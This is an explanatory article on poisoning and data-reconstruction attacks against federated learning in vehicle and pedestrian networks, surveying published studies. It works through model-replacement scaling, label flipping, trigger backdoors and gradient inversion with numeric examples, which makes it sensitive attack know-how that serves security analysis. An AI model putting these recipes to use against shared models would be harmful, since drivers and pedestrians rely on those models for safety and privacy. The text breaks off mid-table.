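# Poisoned updates in wireless federated learning, and the cost of privacy protection for vehicles and pedestrian devices

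## How vehicles and phones train a shared model over radio

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting numbers, called an update, to a central machine, which combines the updates to improve the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to upload.

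A car's cameras and position log record where the driver goes and what the driver does at the wheel. Researchers have therefore proposed that vehicles, and perhaps the phones of nearby pedestrians, train shared models by sending model updates over radio instead of the recorded data. However, someone who alters the numbers in an update can change how the shared model classifies things. Protecting against this uses computing time, bandwidth and battery, which are limited on a car's on-board computer and even more limited on a phone.

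### What an update contains

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, applies a fixed function, and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs match the labels on the training examples. The gradient measures how fast the error grows as each weight or bias increases, and training moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

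*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network to classify the safety messages that vehicles broadcast as malicious or benign, based on 22 features such as position and speed. The first layer has 128 units, so it has 22 × 128 = 2,816 weights and 128 biases. With a second layer of 32 units and two outputs, the network has 7,138 parameters in total. Image models are far larger. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recognise distracted drivers that has about 2.2 million parameters, or roughly 9 megabytes at four bytes each.

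An update is a list of that length. It may hold the new weights and biases, their differences from the old ones, or gradients.

### One training round

The devices that train are the nodes, and the machine that combines their updates is the aggregator. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems*, adapted a protocol for phones to the road, with a roadside unit (a fixed radio station beside the road) as the aggregator. One round goes like this:

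1. The roadside unit announces a training task to the vehicles in range, along with settings such as the number of passes to make over the local data.
2. Vehicles reply that they are available. The roadside unit selects some or all of them and broadcasts the current global model, $w_t$.
3. Each selected vehicle trains its copy on its own data. For every small batch $b$ of examples it computes $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error, $\nabla \ell$ its gradient, and $\eta$ the size of the step.
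4. Each vehicle sends its update back within an agreed time window.
5. If enough updates arrive in time, the roadside unit averages them into a new global model. If not, it abandons the round.

The averaging rule is the one from McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model that node $k$ has after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total for all nodes in the round. Suppose three cars hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, and their values for one weight after training are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. The new global value is 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.30. The formula doesn't limit how much a node can change the result. If the third car had sent 9.0 instead of 0.90, the new value would have been 1.11, even though that car holds only a tenth of the data.

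In this method a node takes many training steps before it reports, while in the simplest alternative it takes one. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They wanted fewer rounds because they assumed that communication was limited, with uploads of 1 megabyte per second or less. They also assumed that the extra computing would put almost no burden on a phone, since phones would take part only while plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi.

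A pedestrian's phone in use on the street meets none of those conditions, and a moving car meets few of them. Al Mallah and colleagues want cars to train the model while driving, because training offline could bias a model of live traffic. In their simulation of downtown Toronto, the longest stretch of road was about 450 metres, which a car crosses in about 0.8 minutes in free-flowing traffic. Ten vehicles took part in each round. A vehicle that loses contact can keep training, provided its update arrives within the time window.

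The radio transfer can fail as well. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, a 2026 simulation study, models a transfer as failing when one piece of it runs out of retransmissions. The roadside unit may try again at the vehicle's next contact, but a deadline at the end of the drive cuts off any transfer still pending. If a protection makes updates bigger or slower to prepare, they still have to be sent in the same amount of time.

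Some designs change which devices do the averaging. *Encoder-Sharing Hierarchical Federated Multi-Task Learning for VANETs* (2026) places intermediate aggregators between the vehicles in a vehicular ad hoc network (VANET) and a central server. Demir and colleagues use no central aggregator, so each vehicle sends its weights to its neighbours and averages those it receives.

### The nodes, the radio links and the tasks

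The on-board unit is the car's radio and computer. *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication*, a keynote from Toyota's research laboratory (Kenney, 2026), lists its parts as satellite positioning, a connection to the car's sensors, a radio, a processor, and a hardware module that guards cryptographic keys. A pedestrian could take part through a smartphone if its radio can use the V2X ("vehicle to everything") band. Horiuchi, reporting on trials with real vehicles, justifies using phones on the grounds that at least 80 percent of the world's population has one, so a pedestrian is probably already carrying one. Those trials used the phones to warn pedestrians of danger, a much lighter task than training a model.

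Messages can take two routes. In what Verizon calls direct V2X, devices send messages to each other on a reserved band near 5.9 gigahertz, without a phone network. Networked V2X uses an operator's mobile network. An update could take either route, and the choice affects who could intercept it.

Direct V2X comes in two incompatible families, one derived from Wi-Fi (the standards 802.11p and 802.11bd) and the other from the 4G and 5G mobile standards. Europe has deployed the Wi-Fi kind in more than 2.5 million vehicles and about 10,000 roadside units, by Kenney's figures, and Japan in more than 700,000 vehicles. The United States has thousands of roadside units but very few equipped vehicles, and it is switching to the mobile-standard family. Under the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), the older Wi-Fi-type roadside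 units must stop operating on 14 December 2026. The simulation of broken transfers described above assumes 802.11p, so its radio conditions fit Europe better than the network now being built in the United States.

Proposed tasks include recognising traffic signs, detecting objects, and predicting trajectories and traffic flow. Work on poisoning also repeatedly uses two others, detecting malicious messages and classifying driver behaviour. Demir and colleagues trained a message classifier on 64,779 simulated safety messages, spread over 94 vehicles, to spot attackers who flood the network. A successful poisoning attack makes the classifier pass malicious messages as benign. Gül and colleagues used more than 50,000 images of drivers in ten classes, including texting, drinking and reaching behind, and gave each node images of only three to five drivers. Models may soon become much larger. *Federated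 Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues, 2026) proposes federated training of large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of sensor data and several tasks at once.

All the attack results from these vehicular studies come from simulation. Gül and colleagues, for instance, ran their six nodes as processes on a single computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. This setup is reasonable for studying how a poisoned average affects a model, but it is a poor guide to what a car can compute.

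### Confidentiality, authenticity and robustness

Discussions of "securing" an update often run together three properties that have little to do with each other.

Confidentiality means that only authorized parties can read an update. It matters because an update can reveal the data it was computed from, a problem known as gradient leakage. Authenticity means that the update comes from its stated sender and was not changed in transit. Robustness means that a harmful update from an accepted sender does little damage to the shared model.

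Encryption can keep an update secret without proving who sent it. In the scheme of Gül and colleagues, nodes encrypt the most revealing parts of their updates with a public key. An attacker on the network who cannot read these parts can still replace them with other data encrypted with the same key and forward the result. Gül and colleagues list this replacement among the threats and add a separate check at the server, which discards a round if the model's error on clean test data jumps.

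Digital signatures address the replacement. The sender signs a message with a private key and attaches a certificate, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. As Kenney explains for safety messages, a valid signature proves that the sender was authorised and that the content did not change after signing. It does not show whether the content was correct when it was signed. Al Mallah and colleagues exploit this gap in their basic attack, in which a vehicle with a valid on-board unit and valid credentials joins the training and sends random numbers as its update under a valid signature.

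Vehicles often change the certificates they use for safety messages, so that nobody can track a driver by linking messages sent more than a few minutes apart. If model updates are sent under the same certificates, these changes would also make it hard to keep a record of which sender has misbehaved.

Some papers treat security and privacy separately. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into security threats, such as poisoning and Sybil attacks (one attacker posing as many participants), and privacy threats, such as leakage. Gül and colleagues call robust aggregation "orthogonal" to the confidentiality their encryption provides, and leave it for future work.

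### How the 2021 survey posed the problem

In *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks*, Talpur and Gurusamy (2021) describe federated learning in which nodes and an aggregator exchange weights, biases and gradients over a wireless channel. An attacker can poison these values in transit and so change the model's predictions or classifications. Nodes therefore need additional privacy algorithms, but these add computation and vehicular nodes have limited resources, so a good solution has to weigh the resources available against the privacy needed. Talpur and Gurusamy add that a method should suit the type of node, because energy matters more to a pedestrian with a smartphone than to a vehicle. They give threats to federated learning only two paragraphs, and say that attacks on it in vehicles were still largely unexplored.

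Talpur and Gurusamy's step from poisoning to privacy algorithms is weak. Poisoning in transit is an authenticity problem, and an algorithm that hides an update does not by itself stop anyone from replacing it. It also does not help against poisoned updates from a sender the aggregator has already accepted. Talpur and Gurusamy note that the reliability of participating nodes matters, but they do not connect this to the choice of protection. Their point that protection takes resources still holds, since signatures and robustness checks take resources too.

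They call tampering with transmitted updates "data poisoning". Most other work, before and since, uses that term for corrupting a node's training examples, and calls tampering with the update itself "model poisoning". *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (2024) makes this distinction, and Demir and colleagues also reserve "data poisoning" for corrupted local data. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), however, argues that model poisoning includes data poisoning, because corrupted examples end up changing the update. The more common usage is still better because it shows what the attacker needed access to.

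A more serious problem is the survey's claim that federated learning is "less-prone to model poisoning attacks" because the aggregator receives no information about how the nodes generate their data. The next sentence, on backdoors (hidden rules that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present), cites *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). That paper starts from nearly the same premise, that the aggregator cannot see how updates are produced, but concludes that this makes federated learning vulnerable.

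Bagdasaryan and colleagues have the stronger argument. To recognise a harmful update, an aggregator needs something to compare it with. The training examples never leave the node, so the aggregator can neither inspect them nor repeat the training to check the result. It could compare the updates with one another, but honest updates differ a good deal because each node trains on a small and peculiar set of data. A car that drives mostly at night, for example, will send unusual updates without being malicious. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the aggregator only the sum of the updates, which rules out even this comparison. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the aggregator then can neither detect an odd update nor trace it to its sender. Perhaps Talpur and Gurusamy had in mind an attacker at the aggregator, who would indeed learn less about the nodes' data,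 but the same secrecy helps an attacker who controls a node.

There are three positions on how to address the problem. One is that nodes should encrypt their updates or add noise to them before sending them. Another is that defenses should focus on checking updates where the aggregator combines them. The third is that protection should suit each node, so that a phone with a low battery doesn't have to do as much work as a car. These positions differ on whether the attacker enters through the radio link or as an accepted participant, whether privacy protection stops poisoning or only hides it, and how much protection a vehicle or a phone can handle.

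## How altered weights, biases and gradients change a classification

Suppose ten vehicles share a pedestrian detector so small that it has a single weight and a single bias. For each image, the camera software works out one number, $x$, which is higher the more a shape in the image looks like a person. The detector then computes a score,

$$s = wx + b,$$

and answers "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. The current global model has $w = 2$ and $b = -1$. A person half hidden behind a parked van gives $x = 0.8$, so the score is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and the detector gets it right.

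All ten vehicles have the same number of training examples, so the roadside unit counts their updates equally. The model has nearly finished learning, and nine of the vehicles send it back unchanged. The tenth sends $w = 2$ and $b = -11$. The averaged bias is (9 × (−1) − 11) / 10 = −2, so the score for the person behind the van falls to 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and the classification flips. All ten vehicles then download this model, including the nine that trained honestly.

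### Three ways to cause the same error

The attacker could change only the weight. If it sends $w = -8$, the average weight is (9 × 2 − 8) / 10 = 1, and the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

In some systems the vehicles send gradients, and the roadside unit uses their average to update the model. Training moves a parameter against its gradient, so an attacker who wants to lower the bias sends a positive gradient. If the learning rate, or step size, is 0.1, lowering the bias from −1 to −2 requires an average gradient of 10, because −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2. If the other nine vehicles send zero, the attacker has to send 100.

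The attacker doesn't need to use these exact values. Any bias below −7, any weight below −5.5 or any gradient above 60 would flip this person's classification.

The change would also flip the answer for other people. The original detector recognises a pedestrian whenever $x$ is above 0.5. Lowering either the bias to −2 or the weight to 1 raises that cutoff to 1.0, so the altered detector misses everyone with $x$ between 0.5 and 1.0. Because the detector has only one input, the attacker can't target one person without affecting others.

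### How much one node has to exaggerate

Federated averaging is a linear combination of the nodes' models (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *FedLAD*), so anything a node adds to its own model is multiplied by that node's share of the average in the global model. With ten equal nodes, each share is a tenth, so an attacker multiplies the change it wants in the global model by ten.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues built a general attack on this, which they call model replacement. Let $w$ now stand for the whole list of parameters in the current global model, $w^*$ for the model the attacker wants to install, and $w_a$ for what it sends. With $N$ equal nodes, the attacker needs

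$$w^* = \frac{1}{N}\Big(w_a + \sum_{i \neq a} w_i\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_a = N w^* - \sum_{i \neq a} w_i .$$

It can't see what the others will send. But if the model has nearly converged, each of them sends back roughly $w$, the sum is about $(N-1)w$, and

$$w_a \approx N(w^* - w) + w .$$

In the example, this gives 10 × (−2 + 1) − 1 = −11 for the bias and 10 × (1 − 2) + 2 = −8 for the weight.

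The formula assumes that the aggregator weights all nodes equally. If it instead weights them by their number of examples, the attacker scales by the inverse of its share, as *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) does. A car with 5 percent of the examples would have to send a bias of −21. If the aggregator doesn't verify the example counts that nodes report, the attacker can also inflate its share by overstating its count.

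It also assumes that the other nodes stay close to $w$. In the experiments in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), the nodes' deviations from $w$ did not cancel out, and the attack used a tunable factor between 1 and $N$ instead of $N$. Small deviations weaken the attack only slightly, though. If the nine honest vehicles sent biases averaging −0.9, the result would be −1.91 instead of −2, and the detector would still miss the person behind the van.

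Not knowing $N$ is a bigger problem for an attacker on the road, where the number of cars in range keeps changing. If twenty vehicles took part, a bias of −11 would bring the average only to −1.5, and the score would stay positive at 0.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the factor a little each round and checking the global model until the attack works.

Finally, the attack works only if the aggregator accepts a number as odd as −11. Clipping, which caps the size of updates, would shrink it, and taking a median would discard it, although attackers have designed updates to get past such rules.

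Without such defences, the attack works very well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars as "bird" if they had a certain feature, such as green paint or a striped wall behind them. The server applied only part of each round's average, so the attacker scaled its update by 100 rather than 10. A single scaled update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 percent without affecting accuracy on the main task. An attacker who corrupted its training data but did not scale the resulting update failed to install the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1 percent of the participants with scaling was as effective as controlling 20 percent without it.

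*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practice because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation. That seems too strong, since the attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment controlled one participant and had no influence on how the server combined updates. A better objection is that an update 100 times too long is easy to spot if the aggregator can see individual updates and the honest ones look alike.

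### What corrupted examples can do

An attacker can corrupt its training examples instead of rewriting its update, so that the normal training software produces a poisoned update. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels examples of one class (the source) as another (the target). In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) study vehicles that relabel photographs of uneven roads as "smooth". They argue that label flipping suits an attacker with only a car's on-board computer, because replacing labels takes much less skill and computing than choosing values for millions of parameters.

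Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, work out how a flipped label gets into the update. A classifier turns its score into a probability $p$. Let $y$ be 1 for an example labelled "pedestrian" and 0 for any other. With the usual error measure, the gradients in the last layer are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,x .$$

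In the pedestrian detector, a score of 0.6 corresponds to $p = 0.65$. For the person behind the van, the bias gradient is 0.65 − 1 = −0.35 with the correct label, so training raises the bias, but 0.65 with the flipped label, so training lowers it. The weight gradient is −0.28 with the correct label and 0.52 with the flipped one, so the attacker's update moves both the weight and the bias in the opposite direction to the honest node's update.

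A false label has a much weaker effect than a forged number because $p - y$ in the same formula always lies between −1 and 1, so no label can produce the bias gradient of 100 used above. If only the bias moved and the other nine vehicles kept sending zero, an attacker who flips labels would need about 105 rounds of one step each to change the answer. In reality, the other vehicles' correctly labelled examples would pull the score back up as soon as it started to fall.

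Taking more training steps before reporting helps the attacker, but each step helps less than the one before. As the attacker's local copy learns the false label, $p$ approaches 0 and the gradient shrinks with it. Lowering the local bias below −7 this way would take roughly 2,300 steps. Attackers who only poison data therefore usually need many nodes, or a Sybil attack that simulates them.

### What each attack leaves in the update

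Random updates are the crudest form of poisoning. In an example from *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2023), malicious members of a group of 15 sent either reversed values or random numbers between −1 and 1. The shared model got worse as the number of malicious members grew, and eventually failed. A random bias in that range would have almost no effect on the one-weight pedestrian detector, because the average bias would be between −1 and −0.8. A large network performs worse because every parameter is off at once. That also makes the attack easy to notice, since the update doesn't resemble an honest one in any layer.

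Label flipping changes an update much less, mostly in the last layer's weights and biases for the source and target classes. Jebreel and colleagues had one node train the same image model, with about 11 million parameters, once with correct labels and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. They treated each update as a vector and measured the angle between the two.

| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, poisoned | Angle between them |
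|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Cat and dog outputs only | 23 | 64 | 115° |
| Other outputs | 55 | 66 | 18° |

An aggregator that compared whole updates would find almost no difference even after a large change in the last layer, because the whole update is nearly 5,000 times as long as its last-layer part. *FL-Defender* (2022) adds that the last layer can also hide the attack when it has many classes, because attackers and honest nodes agree about most of them. The message classifier from Demir and colleagues should be easier to check. By the layer sizes given earlier, its last layer has only 66 of the 7,138 parameters, and any flip involves both of its classes.

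The size of an update is little help here. *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that label flipping can produce updates of normal size. The mark becomes harder to interpret when honest nodes have very different data. In a test on handwritten digits, Jebreel and colleagues gave each node examples of a single digit. Four nodes with sevens relabelled them as ones, and their updates were very close to those of honest nodes whose digits really were ones. Vehicles won't have data that specialised, but data from a car that only drives on motorways is closer to this case than the evenly mixed data in many experiments.

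A backdoor can leave every classification unchanged until its trigger appears. For example, the pedestrian detector could have a second input, $z$, which is 1 if a certain sticker is in view and 0 otherwise. Its weight, $v$, is currently 0. The attacker sends the honest values for $w$ and $b$ along with $v = -10$, and the average $v$ becomes −1. The person behind the van still scores 0.6 without the sticker, but 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 with it.

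The honest vehicles won't correct this, because their gradient for $v$ is $(p - y)z$, which is zero for every image without the sticker. They therefore keep sending back $v = -1$.

Real networks rarely have a separate weight for the trigger, and honest training gradually weakens backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors' success rate declined gradually after the attack. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest nodes' own images. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes an attack called Neurotoxin that tries to avoid this weakening by changing only parameters that honest nodes seldom update. It also describes attackers who split a trigger into fragments and each train on one, so that no single update contains the whole pattern.

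Backdoors don't all look the same in the updates that carry them. Installing one in a single round produces a very large update, but a patient attacker can spread small changes over many rounds and nodes. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) proposes looking for subtler signs and scores every update on 28 numerical features.

Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels alone and changes the features. In the pedestrian example, the attacker would take images of empty road, correctly labelled "no pedestrian", and edit them until $x = 0.8$. For the training rule this is the same as relabelling the person behind the van, because either way the model sees $x = 0.8$ with $y = 0$ and the gradient is identical. (In a large network the match would be looser, since an edited road differs from a real person in other respects.)

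Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues consider clean-label poisoning generally harder to detect than flipped labels, because the examples contradict their labels less visibly. The difference matters for defenses that can inspect the examples, such as security software on the car, but not for the aggregator, which never sees them. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on vehicles' safety messages and found that its success rose with the number of attacked vehicles, while accuracy on clean messages hardly changed.

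### Errors that overall accuracy hides

An untargeted attack makes the model less accurate overall. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), model poisoning made three kinds of neural network answer essentially at random when the system had no outlier detection. An operator who tests a model before releasing it will notice the drop in accuracy. Liu and Papadimitratos give this as a reason for worrying more about targeted attacks.

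Source recall and attack success rate measure the effect of a targeted attack. Source recall is the share of source-class examples, here uneven roads, that the model still classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of those examples that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants, here "smooth". The direction of the error matters because a car that mistakes an uneven road for a smooth one may drive too fast, whereas the opposite mistake mainly slows traffic.

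Overall accuracy can hide such an error. Losing one class entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the examples (Dahme, 2026, *Poisoned Acoustics*). If 3 percent of the test images show a pedestrian and the model misses them all, accuracy might fall from 95 to 92 percent. This assumes that the attack doesn't affect the other classes.

Checking accuracy separately for each class would reveal that the model misses pedestrians, but it would not reveal a backdoor, because clean test images don't contain the trigger.

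*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates an attack on a model that controls a car's speed rather than classifying anything. Without the attack, the cars in a line stayed 4.8 to 20 metres apart. With a poisoned model, the leading car braked hard and the one behind it kept accelerating until they collided.

### Attacks on simulated vehicle networks

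In *SPIN*, Khowaja, Khuwaja and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed was the first simulation of poisoning combined with data reconstruction in a vehicular network. Nine honest cars and one attacker trained an image classifier together for 100 rounds.

The attacker intercepts another car's update on its way to the roadside unit. It then creates random images and labels, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the images and labels until that gradient is as close as possible to the intercepted one. The adjusted images resemble the other car's training data. The attacker uses them to train an image generator, mislabels the generated images, trains a model on those, and submits the model like any other participant. Each new global model helps the attacker improve the generator, so the damage grows over the rounds.

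Accuracy fell by up to 19 percent from about 97 percent on handwritten digits, and by up to 22 percent from about 94 percent on traffic signs. As a control, Khowaja and colleagues had the attacker submit a model trained on the reconstructed images with correct labels. Accuracy rose to about 98 percent on both tasks, so the false labels caused the drop.

The 22 percent figure comes from a test that used only four of the data set's 43 traffic signs (stop, do not enter, 20 km/h and 120 km/h). One attacker among ten participants also has a much larger share of the average than it would in a big fleet. The figure measures the overall loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show that the attacker could choose which sign the model gets wrong. The attacker in *SPIN* intercepts the other car's update but only reads it, and sends the poison in its own update.

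Two studies from 2025 cover more vehicles and more kinds of attack. Both simulate a network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which have data, and use the safety-message classifier and serverless averaging between neighbours described earlier. Those 94 vehicles have between 86 and 2,514 training messages each, with an average of 689.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested a general attack that flips labels in both directions. Without an attack, the vehicles reached an average accuracy of 0.80 when they trained together, compared with 0.68 when each trained alone. The researchers then flipped every label on the 25, 47 or 70 vehicles that learned best on their own, and average accuracy fell to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.53 respectively. With 47 poisoned, or half of the vehicles, sharing was slightly worse than training alone on clean data. With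 70 poisoned, the average was close to chance and the worst vehicle scored 0.31. The errors spread over several hops to vehicles with clean data.

A real attacker wouldn't know which vehicles learn best, so the researchers also chose targets by how well connected the vehicles were, which an attacker could observe over the air. One ranking uses the average size of the connected group that a vehicle belongs to. With 25 or 47 vehicles, choosing targets by this ranking did more damage than choosing the best learners.

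The second study, Demir and colleagues' work on targeted attacks, used the same ranking but flipped labels only from "malicious" to "benign". The table compares the two studies in cases where the attacker flipped every label it could.

| Vehicles attacked, of 94 | Average accuracy, labels flipped both ways | Malicious messages passed as benign, labels flipped one way | Benign messages classified correctly, labels flipped one way |
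|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 47 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The targeted attack works much like lowering the bias in the pedestrian detector. It pushes all answers towards "benign", so the model lets more malicious messages through and gets more of the benign ones right. If half of the test messages were malicious, the last row would give an overall accuracy of about 0.53, which any operator would notice. The attack could pass unnoticed only if malicious messages were rare in the test data.

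The backdoor is harder to detect. The attacker takes some malicious training messages, sets their reported position to (0, 0), and relabels them as benign. Later, the attacker sends malicious messages that report the same position. This changes 2 of the 22 features, and (0, 0) lies inside the simulated area, so the value doesn't look impossible.

When a single vehicle trained alone, poisoning 3 percent of the data made the model classify 83 percent of malicious messages containing the trigger as benign, and poisoning 10 percent raised this to 94 percent. At 10 percent, errors on messages without the trigger had barely changed. The model missed 26 percent of malicious messages, down from 27 percent before the attack, and raised false alarms on 16 percent of benign ones, up from 15 percent. Heavier poisoning exposes the attack, because with half of the data poisoned, the model missed 65 percent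 of malicious messages even without the trigger.

Sharing models made the backdoor much harder to install. The attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach an average success rate of 90 percent across the network. With 10 poisoned vehicles, the rate barely exceeded 20 percent. Demir and colleagues conclude that distributed learning offers substantial resilience to backdoors.

This holds for attackers who only corrupt data, since none of the attacked vehicles in the tests scaled up its update. In a network without a server, the $N$ in the replacement formula is the number of models that one vehicle averages, which can be far smaller than 94. A single attacker who used the formula could probably replace its neighbours' models in one round. It is less clear how far the backdoor would then spread, because every further average dilutes it.

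## The case for protecting updates on the node with encryption or noise

Once a car has sent an update by radio, its owner can't control who copies it or how long they keep it. Someone who can't extract anything from a recorded update today can try again with a better method in five years. The update therefore has to be protected before transmission, which only the node can do.

The driver may also have no reason to trust whoever receives the updates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, note that the aggregator can be a third-party computing centre rather than the company offering the service, and that it may try to extract private information from the updates or be hijacked. Without a central aggregator, the exposure is wider because each vehicle sends its weights directly to every neighbour.

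Regulators already take the risk seriously. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project did not continue. Regulators could raise similar concerns about a carmaker that collects updates from driver-facing cameras.

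### Reconstructing training data from an update

In the one-weight pedestrian detector, an eavesdropper can recover the exact input with one division. The person behind the van produced a bias gradient of −0.35 and a weight gradient of −0.28. The weight gradient is the bias gradient multiplied by $x$, so dividing −0.28 by −0.35 gives $x = 0.8$. The eavesdropper also learns the label, because the bias gradient $p - y$ is negative only if the car labelled the image "pedestrian".

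Averaging gradients over several images makes the input harder to recover. Suppose the car also trains on an image of empty road with $x = 0.3$, whose gradients are 0.40 for the bias and 0.12 for the weight. The averages over both images are about 0.0235 for the bias and −0.0815 for the weight. Dividing the weight average by the bias average gives about −3.5, which matches neither image's $x$.

For larger networks, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced the division with a search. The attacker needs the observed gradient $g$ and the current global model $w$, which every participant has. The search goes as follows:

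1. Fill a dummy image $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute the gradient they would produce.
3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and $g$.
4. Change $x'$ and $y'$ slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'} \big\lVert \nabla_w \ell(w; x', y') - g \big\rVert^2 .$$

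This reverses ordinary training by keeping the weights fixed and changing the data. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 steps per image and recovered digits, small photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. They also recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a language model's gradients. *iDLG* (2020) simplified the search by first inferring the label from the last layer's gradient, much as the sign of the bias gradient reveals the label in the detector.

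If the car sends new weights instead of a gradient, the attacker can recover the gradient by subtracting the old weights and dividing by the learning rate. *Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of these attacks, points out that the attacker must know or guess that rate. In Khowaja and colleagues' traffic-sign simulation, the attacker used the same kind of search to copy another car's images.

### How much an attacker recovers from realistic batches

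The first demonstrations of the attack were run under conditions that favored the attacker. Zhu and colleagues used untrained networks and changed the architecture so that the search would run smoothly. Two later reviews tested the attack under more realistic conditions and found it much weaker.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that reconstruction worked for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. They scored each reconstruction by its perceptual distance from the original and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With batches of four small photographs, the distance was 0.02 after one local training step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Even the better reconstructions lost detail, such as the time shown on a clock whose outline survived.

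Du and colleagues also prove a limit by counting. If the batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, different batches can produce exactly the same gradient. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so for a model with 2.2 million parameters, like the one for distracted drivers, the limit is 14 such images. (An attacker who knows what real photographs look like can rule out many of the false solutions, so this isn't a guarantee of safety.)

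Valadi and colleagues tested models closer to what a car would run. Three object detectors resisted reconstruction even when the update came from one image and one training step. The smallest, YOLOv8-nano, leaked faint structure, but only when the node computed its update in a mode meant for using a model rather than training it. Among standard image classifiers at 224 × 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch stopped this. The researchers conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable in modern, well-tuned vision models. They attacked only one target image in each setting, which limits the evidence, although they chose targets that looked vulnerable.

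Attacks published in 2026 weaken both reassurances, at least for some architectures. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) presents an attack on updates that sum many local steps. The attacker sees only the model before and after training, fits a curve between the two, and matches the average gradient along it. On small colour images, the reconstructions scored 26.5 decibels after 100 steps and 23.2 after 250, where higher means closer to the original. A standard attack from 2020 scored 15.0 and 12.3. The networks had only two convolutional layers, so the result may not carry over to a car's camera model, but a few extra local steps are no longer a safe defence for small networks.

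*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses the same division. It requires a first layer in which every unit receives the whole input and outputs zero unless its score is positive. If only one example in the batch activates a unit, that unit's gradient comes from that example alone, so the division recovers the example exactly. The attacker then computes the example's contribution to the gradients of all the other units and subtracts it, which leaves more units with a single unknown example. In the two-image case above, an attacker who had learned $x = 0.8$ from another unit could subtract that image's contributions, −0.35 and −0.28, and recover the second image from the remainder as 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3.

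The table gives the share of examples that a server recovered without altering the model. The phone data are motion-sensor measurements of people walking, sitting and so on.

| Examples in the batch | ImageNet photographs | Phone motion data | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 100% | 48.4% |
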